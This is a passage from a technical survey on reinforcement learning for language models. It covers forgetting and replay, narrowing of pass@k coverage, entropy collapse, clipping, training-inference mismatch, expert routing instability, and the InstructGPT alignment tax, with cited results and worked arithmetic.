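| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 / 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 / 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 / 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.3 / 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.7 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
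| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.2 / 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 / 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8 / 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay helped pass@64 everywhere, but its effect on pass@1 was uneven. Both Llama models and the Qwen2.5-3B coding model finished within a point of standard RL. Replay also lowered attained gain in all six mathematics and coding runs, so it slows learning somewhat while preventing forgetting. And in those six runs, pass@64 with replay was still slightly below the base model's. Replay prevented most of the narrowing there, but it did not widen what the models could solve. (In the earlier SFT experiment, adding replay to the ordered data reduced forgetting in all six cases but lowered pass@1 in three.)

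The problem was most extreme on Cryptarithm. After standard RL, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved about a third of the puzzles every time and the rest never. Within about 150 steps, almost no training prompt produced a group with both correct and incorrect answers, and learning stopped. Shen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The unrecovered loss of only 0.2 points seems at odds with that explanation, but this measure is barely affected by the loss of rare abilities. If the chance of solving a puzzle falls from 2% to zero, the loss on that puzzle is 2 points, although its pass@64 falls from 73% to zero.

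These comparisons match the number of updates but not the compute, since the replay runs also trained on stored answers at every step. They also include only the kind of problem used in training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own initial answers damaged its other abilities, so replaying successes may not protect those abilities. Replaying general text is a separate remedy for that damage.

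### Other ways to protect earlier successes

A KL penalty was less effective than replay in the same study. On mathematics, Shen and colleagues raised the learning rate from the usual $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Standard RL collapsed at both higher rates. Adding a KL penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse, while runs with replay stayed stable and kept improving. The KL run at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ learned less and forgot more than the replay run at $6 \times 10^{-6}$.

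This makes sense because the reference model is usually the base model, so the penalty does not protect solutions that the model discovers later in the run. Some recipes reset the reference periodically. The base models could already solve about 85% of coding problems within 64 attempts. A stronger penalty did preserve most of that coverage, but it sharply limited what the models learned.

Shen and colleagues also tried to restore the missing training signal directly. They compared each rollout's score with the average of the last 64 or 128 scores for the same problem, so a group of eight failures still produced an update if the model had solved the problem before. On coding, this improved pass@1 over standard RL and preserved some coverage, but the models forgot considerably more than with replay. Discouraging the latest failures seems to prevent less forgetting than training on a stored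 solution.

ReMind, a method from Qin and colleagues, stores problems instead of answers. It puts mastered problems in a queue for the model to retry later, and any problem the model now gets partly wrong goes back in the queue. These reviews made up only about 2% of the training prompts, but they raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25% with GRPO to 64.06%. The method cannot bring back a solution that the model no longer samples, so it must catch losses early. Nobody has compared it directly with the replay method of Shen and colleagues.

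### Does RL narrow what a model can solve?

The falls in pass@64 above are an example of a pattern that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) documented across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and that researchers have debated since. Yue and colleagues compared RL models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did. During one of the team's own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

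RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$, because pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on the hardest problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100% because it almost certainly solves both problems within 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and reduces it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

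Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new reasoning. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, although that check covered only two problems.

Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 during training helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which agrees with the later finding that such a penalty preserves coverage poorly. Falling entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage, because the RL model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$ when its sampling temperature was raised to match the base model's entropy.

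SFT on a stronger model's answers had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ tested. SFT can therefore widen coverage of the task it teaches, even though it often damages unrelated abilities, so good results on one kind of retention are weak evidence of good results on the other.

### Lucky guesses and unsuitable prompts

One objection is that a base model may reach the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a right answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Base at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

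Lucky guesses probably aren't the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard grade-school problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They saw the same narrowing in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, assuming that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But a model can reason correctly more often on average and still lose its only way of solving some problems.

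The measured gain from RL also depends on the prompt. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reproduced large gains like those of Wen and colleagues in a 100-step mathematics run, using a prompt template that told the model not to think first. The share of problems solved with correct reasoning at least once in 192 attempts rose by 36 points, mostly because the template had lowered the base model's score. When the base model could think before answering, RL still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points but did not expand overall coverage.

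### Where coverage grows

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that RL can widen or narrow coverage depending on the task, and that narrowing is more common on varied problems that the base model can already sometimes solve. Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in Qwen3-14B-Base. After RL on mathematics, it solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts on most mathematics benchmarks. But on BoxNet, a planning task it rarely solved beforehand, the share of problems it solved in 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0% to 51.0%, and pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. On a programming benchmark, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

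They also compared the strategies used in the answers. In equal-sized samples, the base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question and the RL model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This does not show that the strategies were new, since the base model might have used them in a larger sample.

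Shen and colleagues found a similar split, with standard RL widening coverage on both kinds of logic puzzle and narrowing it on mathematics and coding. A likely reason is that one good method solves nearly all puzzles of a kind, so learning it helps even with puzzles the model could never solve before. Mathematics benchmarks need many methods, and a model trained to favour some of them can lose others.

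Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed every attempt at a larger number that it had previously solved. Some of these changes are probably luck, since a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time.

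The researchers attribute the net loss to overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss with almost no reduction in pass@1.

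One test updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, making those wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version that weights problems by how much they can still improve coverage matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is only three problems. The refined version had lower pass@1 than GRPO on most of the benchmarks.

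Coverage can also grow early in a run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, far larger than those in the other experiments. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and suggests that narrowing happens when the model has already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL.

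RL might add abilities more readily on tasks that involve using tools, since web text contains few examples of them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL widened a 7B model's coverage on questions that require one search to build on another, while SFT on the same data narrowed it. The training set had only 200 problems.

A much larger comparison, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested 14 base models and their post-trained versions on three tool-use benchmarks. In 36 of the 42 cases, the base model benefited more from extra attempts, measured by adding up the gains over 128 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B always solved from 0% to 26.0%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44.0%. The 31B base model overtook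 its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the 4B base model did not do so within 128, so larger models may have more coverage to lose. The companies that made these models don't fully disclose their training, which probably included SFT, so RL may not be responsible for all of the loss. The base models also received extra help with the format of tool calls.

Longer RL on more varied tasks is one proposed way to widen coverage, and the developers of ProRL reported lasting gains from it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a later version of ProRL, with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from solving familiar problems more reliably. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage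 points, after subtracting the reverse cases, where the RL model failed all eight and the starting model did not. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. For the later ProRL model, the whole gain on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing within that limit.

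## How reinforcement learning runs become unstable

An RL run is unstable when the reward collapses on the task it targets, when entropy falls to almost zero or rises sharply, or when the gradient norm keeps growing. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and it indicates how strongly a batch pushes the weights to change. All of these signs can appear in training logs. Forgetting is a separate problem, because a model can lose old abilities while its training reward climbs smoothly, and detecting it requires testing those abilities.

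Instability and forgetting can cause each other. An unstable run makes large or misdirected updates to weights that other abilities also use. When Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, extended the first stage of a long run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly fell. Forgetting can also destabilize training, because a model that forgets its rare solutions has fewer prompts left to learn from. This may be why replaying old successes prevented collapse at higher learning rates in the study by Shen and colleagues.

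### Entropy collapse

In an entropy collapse, the policy becomes nearly certain of its answers early in training and stops producing alternatives. RL samples likely answers most often, and pretrained models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so training mostly reinforces answers that were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one update changes the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for each answer:

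$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x),\; \pi(y \mid x)\,A(x,y)\big)$$

When the likely answers have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, a model that gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 20% has an entropy of 0.50. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the likely answer's probability rises to about 85% if it is correct, and entropy falls to 0.43. If the unlikely answer is correct, the likely answer's probability drops to 74% and entropy rises to 0.57. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and entropy kept falling throughout the run.

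They also trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy $R$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 46% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so $b - a$ is a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

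A good fit doesn't show that a model must give up entropy to improve, because many pairs of quantities that change quickly and then level off together will fit a simple curve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run. Entropy was also a poor guide to accuracy overall. The correlation between them was −0.89 on a programming test, as a trade-off would produce, but below 0.1 on two mathematics benchmarks and +0.63 on instruction following.

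Cui and colleagues fitted their law only to runs without entropy control and warned that it may not be universal. The ceiling therefore seems to come from the standard training recipe, and better entropy control can raise it.

Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapsed further when the training set was smaller, and usually when its problems were more alike. Entropy also fell on prompts from outside the training domain, though by less, so training on mathematics can make a model's answers on other subjects less varied too. This loss of entropy is hard to detect from accuracy, since a model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on 17,000.

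A steep fall in entropy during the first few hundred steps is the clearest warning sign. A fixed entropy bonus can counter this, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, 0.01 made entropy rise out of control, and 0.005 held it steady without improving accuracy over the baselines. A few tokens cause most of the fall in entropy. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their method, KL-Cov, penalises changes only on the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

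Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, also affects stability. Liu, Diao and colleagues saw reward and AIME scores deteriorate early at a temperature of 0.6 but improve steadily in a run at 1.2. The higher temperature delayed the fall in entropy but did not prevent it, so they also used a small KL penalty and looser clipping.

### Stale data and clipping

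RL systems usually sample a large batch of rollouts, split it into several mini-batches and update the model once on each. From the second update on, the rollouts come from a slightly older policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio for each token $y_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the batch. Suppose the old policy chose token A 80% of the time and token B 20%, and the new policy would choose each 50% of the time. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. Weighting the old samples by these ratios gives each token its new share, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The weighting also adds noise, because a few samples of B now have large weights.

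Clipping limits how far old samples can push the policy. For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(w_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the two bounds to the nearest bound. Both $\varepsilon$ values are often 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it and has 0.13 now, its ratio is 1.3. With a positive advantage, the second term is smaller and constant, so the token gets no further push upwards. With a negative advantage, the first term applies, and training can still push the token back down.

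These bounds also affect entropy. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it, whereas one at 80% can rise to 96%. Jin and colleagues found that raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28, a change known as clip-higher, prevented entropy collapse and made entropy rise. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.28 instead caused the worst collapse of all their variants, because it let training push unlikely tokens down further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same two effects. Clip-higher may not be enough for long runs. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, it helped early on, but the runs gradually became unstable and accuracy declined.

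More updates per batch make the data staler. When Jin and colleagues increased the updates per batch from one to two and then four, entropy changed faster and training reward rose, but average accuracy on held-out mathematics improved by less than a point and pass@64 fell. A widening gap between training reward and test scores is therefore a useful warning. The simplest fix is to make fewer updates per batch. Removing clipping did no harm when there were few updates per batch.

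### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The ratios can be wrong even before the first update. Most RL systems generate rollouts with a fast inference program, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with a different program. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

Rounding matters because training usually stores numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but little precision. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format with a smaller range, has eight times the precision, and either order of addition gives about 1.0059.

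*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the true ratio into an update ratio and a mismatch ratio. Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.16 with the same weights, and an update raises the trainer's probability to 0.18. The update ratio is 0.18/0.16 = 1.125 and the mismatch ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, so the true ratio is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. Standard clipping uses only the update ratio, so the trainer treats the token as more likely than it was at sampling, even though it is less likely.

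Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured how this mismatch affects the training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should train it to solve close to 100% of them. Two of the methods below multiply updates by the mismatch ratio. Truncation caps large ratios, while masking discards answers whose ratio is too large. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training frameworks.

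| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73 / 84 | collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated ratio per token | BF16 | 82 / 88 | collapsed |
| GRPO, masked ratio per answer | BF16 | 95 | stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance ratios | FP16 | 99 | stable |

The ratio for a whole answer is noisy because it multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. If every token's ratio is 1.001, a 4,000-token answer has a ratio of about 55. Before each collapse, the gap between sampler and trainer grew until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one and near 0 in the other. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also made runs more stable on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

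*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later disputed that precision is the root cause. Its FP16 runs on a Qwen3 base model collapsed much as BF16 runs had. Gradient norm and mismatch rose together during training, and cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. Answer length surged from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, a warning sign well before the 4B model collapsed near step 300. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of answer length, so a fourfold increase in length raises the bound 16 times.

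One fix is to halve the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before response length surges. This stabilised training for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, including runs in FP16. The factor of 1.8 comes from those two models, so other runs may need a different one. With the 4B model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps worked, but 250 only postponed the collapse.

A mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can be enough to make an otherwise stable run collapse, even if adjusting the learning rate can prevent it. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B twice with REINFORCE, changing only the sampler. One run used vLLM, and the other used a sampler they built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With vLLM, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after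 step 280, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching sampler, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. Numerical errors may start the problem and large updates amplify it, which would explain why both the sampler and the learning rate matter.

The same experiments show that the problem may not show up in commonly logged metrics. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the usual KL estimates barely moved, because they compared the trainer's new probabilities with its own old ones. Detecting the problem requires comparing the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's on the same tokens and weights. The run still failed with the sampler's probabilities in the ratio, because the gradient still followed the trainer's arithmetic. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the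 opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when the sampler matched the trainer.

Stable training may not require the trainer and sampler to agree exactly. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained four Qwen-family models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all four collapsed with default BF16 settings. They then made the trainer round at the same points as the sampler in just one part of the network, the calculation that encodes token positions. All four runs became stable, and the training computation took at most about 2% longer in the three models they timed.

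This change reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22%, so where errors occur seems to matter more than their average size. BF16 runs were stable when the sampler and trainer both used compiled code or both used uncompiled code, but collapsed when only one used compiled code. Agreement between the sampler and trainer therefore mattered more in these runs than numerical precision. The evidence covers only mathematics and one family of models.

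The mismatch can also contribute to entropy collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using FP16 and fixing rounded log-probabilities made entropy rise instead of collapse when training Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, which tests how well models use apps. Finding the cause in a large system still takes a lot of work. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a November report on models for operations research, explains that researchers can't locate the faulty calculation from training curves and final outputs, and describes a procedure for tracing it.

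### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many small networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router sends every token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts competing for the last place score 0.3120 and 0.3119, a tiny rounding difference or a small weight update can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights.

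*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that in the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts active for a given rollout changed after each RL update. Importance ratios for individual tokens then fluctuated wildly, and GRPO failed to converge properly. Engineers can watch for this by logging the share of active experts that changes and the spread of the token ratios.

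The team's first fix was Routing Replay, which records the experts the old policy used for each token and makes the new policy use the same ones when it calculates the ratio. Both probabilities then come from the same part of the network. This made GRPO converge, but it takes extra memory and communication and may stop the model from using its full capacity.

GSPO, their second fix, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length $|y|$:

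$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose a change of experts raises one token's ratio to 1.5 in a 2,000-token answer and leaves the others at 1. GRPO uses the ratio of 1.5 for that token, but GSPO's ratio for the whole answer is only about 1.0002, which is within the Qwen team's clipping bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO clips whole answers and gives every token in an answer the same weight. Training with GSPO was stable without Routing Replay, and the model learned faster than it did using GRPO with Routing Replay, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

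The importance ratio itself may add little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO's clipping, with and without the ratios as weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO probably works because it discards answers whose probability has changed too much.

GSPO also doesn't remove the disagreement between sampler and trainer. In BF16 tests by Qi and colleagues on a model without experts, training with GSPO stayed stable longer than training with GRPO and truncated ratios, but it eventually became unstable. A newer form of routing replay addresses the disagreement directly by making the trainer reuse the experts that the sampler chose. Ke and colleagues credit this method to Ma and colleagues and report that it stabilises training.

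Preventing a collapse may be much easier than repairing one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings did not rescue a collapsed run. Liu, Diao and colleagues recovered from falling scores by resetting the reference model and the optimiser state, but their model was far smaller and was not a mixture-of-experts model.

### Two losses in one optimiser

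Some remedies for forgetting add a supervised loss on text to the RL loss. The two losses can be badly balanced even if each works well alone, because their gradients differ in size, in noise and in how the software averages them.

Supervised and RL gradients differ in size because the two losses use different tokens. A supervised loss raises the correct token's score with a gradient of size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. For a surprising word in web text, with $p = 0.01$, the gradient is 0.99. RL multiplies $1 - p$ by the advantage, and its rollouts consist mostly of tokens the model found likely. For a token with $p = 0.9$ and an advantage of 0.25, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, about a fortieth as large. Gradients from positive and negative advantages within a group also partly cancel.

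Suppose the text gradient has a norm of 2.0 and the RL gradient has a norm of 0.1, at right angles to each other. Their sum has a norm of $\sqrt{4.00 + 0.01} \approx 2.0$ and points almost entirely in the text direction. In an RL-only run, the small norm would hardly matter, because Adam would scale the updates up. In a mixed run, Adam's scaling depends mostly on the text gradient, so the RL gradient moves the weights only about 5% as far as the text gradient does. Multiplying the text loss by 0.05 gives both gradients a norm of 0.1.

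Text and RL gradients with equal norms can still influence the model unequally, because part of each gradient is noise that changes direction from batch to batch. Suppose both norms are 1, but the part that keeps the same direction is 0.5 for text and 0.1 for RL. Over 100 steps of equal size, these parts add up to 50 and 10, so text moves the model five times as far in a consistent direction. RL gradients are likely to be noisier, since each rollout gets only one score.

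Averaging the loss over all tokens can shift the balance between rollouts and text during a run. If a batch has equal numbers of rollouts and text passages, all 1,000 tokens long, text makes up half of the loss. When the rollouts grow to 4,000 tokens, as they nearly did in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the share of text falls to a fifth without any change in settings. Averaging within each rollout first, as GRPO's original formula does, avoids this.

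Liu, Diao and colleagues saw the same problem when the second term in the loss was a KL penalty rather than a term computed on text. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the policy updates shrank. They fixed this by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model from time to time, which brought the penalty back to zero.

A text loss has no reference to reset, so its weight has to change instead. Jin and colleagues adjusted the weight of their entropy bonus automatically during training. At every step, their rule raised the weight by a fixed amount if entropy was below its target and lowered it otherwise. A similar rule could raise the weight of the text loss when scores on held-out text get worse and lower it when they recover. Logging the gradient norm of each loss before adding the gradients would show whether either loss dominates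 the update.

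## Replaying general text alongside narrow training

Mixing general text into a narrow training run continues to train the model on abilities that the narrow data doesn't exercise. In supervised fine-tuning, a data mix with just 1% pretraining text can prevent most of the forgetting. There is less evidence for RL, and most of it comes from a 2022 study that used eight passages of pretraining text for every rollout.

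### The alignment tax

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) produced InstructGPT from GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used PPO to increase the reward model's scores for the models' answers to about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

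People much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, but RL had made them worse at reading comprehension, translation and some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the loss of other abilities when a model is trained to do what its users want. They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use more capable but unaligned models.

To reduce it, they added pretraining text to the RL objective. Training maximised

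$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model that RL started from, and $z$ is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. The KL coefficient β was 0.02 and the text coefficient γ was 27.8. For each small batch of rollouts, the software calculated the RL gradient and the text gradient separately, multiplied the text gradient by γ and added the two. A run used 256,000 rollouts with eight passages for each, or about 2 million passages in total.

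The table shows scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples. HellaSwag scores are accuracy, and the others measure overlap with reference answers or translations.

| Test | GPT-3 | RL without text | RL with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
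| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay recovered all of the lost performance on HellaSwag and SQuADv2, and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. The runs without replay also had some protection, because the data used for their starting model's supervised fine-tuning included 10% pretraining data.

Replay helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RL model 13.1 and the RL model with replay 15.2. RL probably wasn't the main cause of this loss, because a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8. With worked examples, that supervised model scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3 did, so it could still do the task. It had most likely stopped giving the short answers the test expects.

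Replay also slowed forgetting but did not stop it. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the 1.3B run to 512,000 rollouts, the model started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 but gradually fell slightly below it on both. They ran three random seeds, all with the same text term as the shorter runs. A replay setting that works for a short run may therefore be too weak for a long one.

### Choosing the coefficient and the amount of text

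On the 1.3B model, a text coefficient of 20 or more reversed the score declines on DROP and SQuADv2. Larger values reduced the reward on held-out prompts, although people's ratings of the answers barely changed. A value of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. Raising the KL coefficient instead, even to 100 times its default, did not fully restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward.

The effect of the value 27.8 depends on how the software averages and scales each loss, so the number is not much use to other developers. It also doesn't mean the text had 27.8 times as much influence as the reward.

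The amount of text matters separately from its coefficient, γ. With γ fixed, more passages make the direction of the average pull towards old abilities more reliable, but don't make the pull stronger. A coefficient of 27.8 multiplies the noise in the text gradient as well as the useful part. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passages averaged, so increasing from four passages per rollout to eight cuts it by 29%, and increasing from eight to 32 halves it. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. Ouyang and colleagues chose eight as a compromise between this loss and training time.

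Adding text may also have made RL more stable. In tests of different learning rates on the 1.3B and 6B models, every run without text diverged above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$, while runs with text were less sensitive to the learning rate. This may be because rollouts can get worse when the model does, while the text comes from a fixed corpus and stays the same.

Alibaba's first Qwen models were trained with the same kind of text term. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Qwen Technical Report* that the term needs far more pretraining data than RL data to be effective. Setting its coefficient too high considerably impeded learning from the reward model, while setting it too low hardly reduced the alignment tax. They give no figures for these effects.

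Bai and colleagues disagree with Ouyang and colleagues about how well a KL penalty prevents forgetting. Bai and colleagues found that a KL coefficient of 0.04 was enough to prevent losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not in code and mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues found that reading comprehension was among InstructGPT's worst losses, and that no KL coefficient fully repaired it. Both findings could be right, because Bai and colleagues limit theirs to their own reward model, and a reward that the model can satisfy with smaller changes would leave less damage to prevent.

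### Curated samples in Kimi K2

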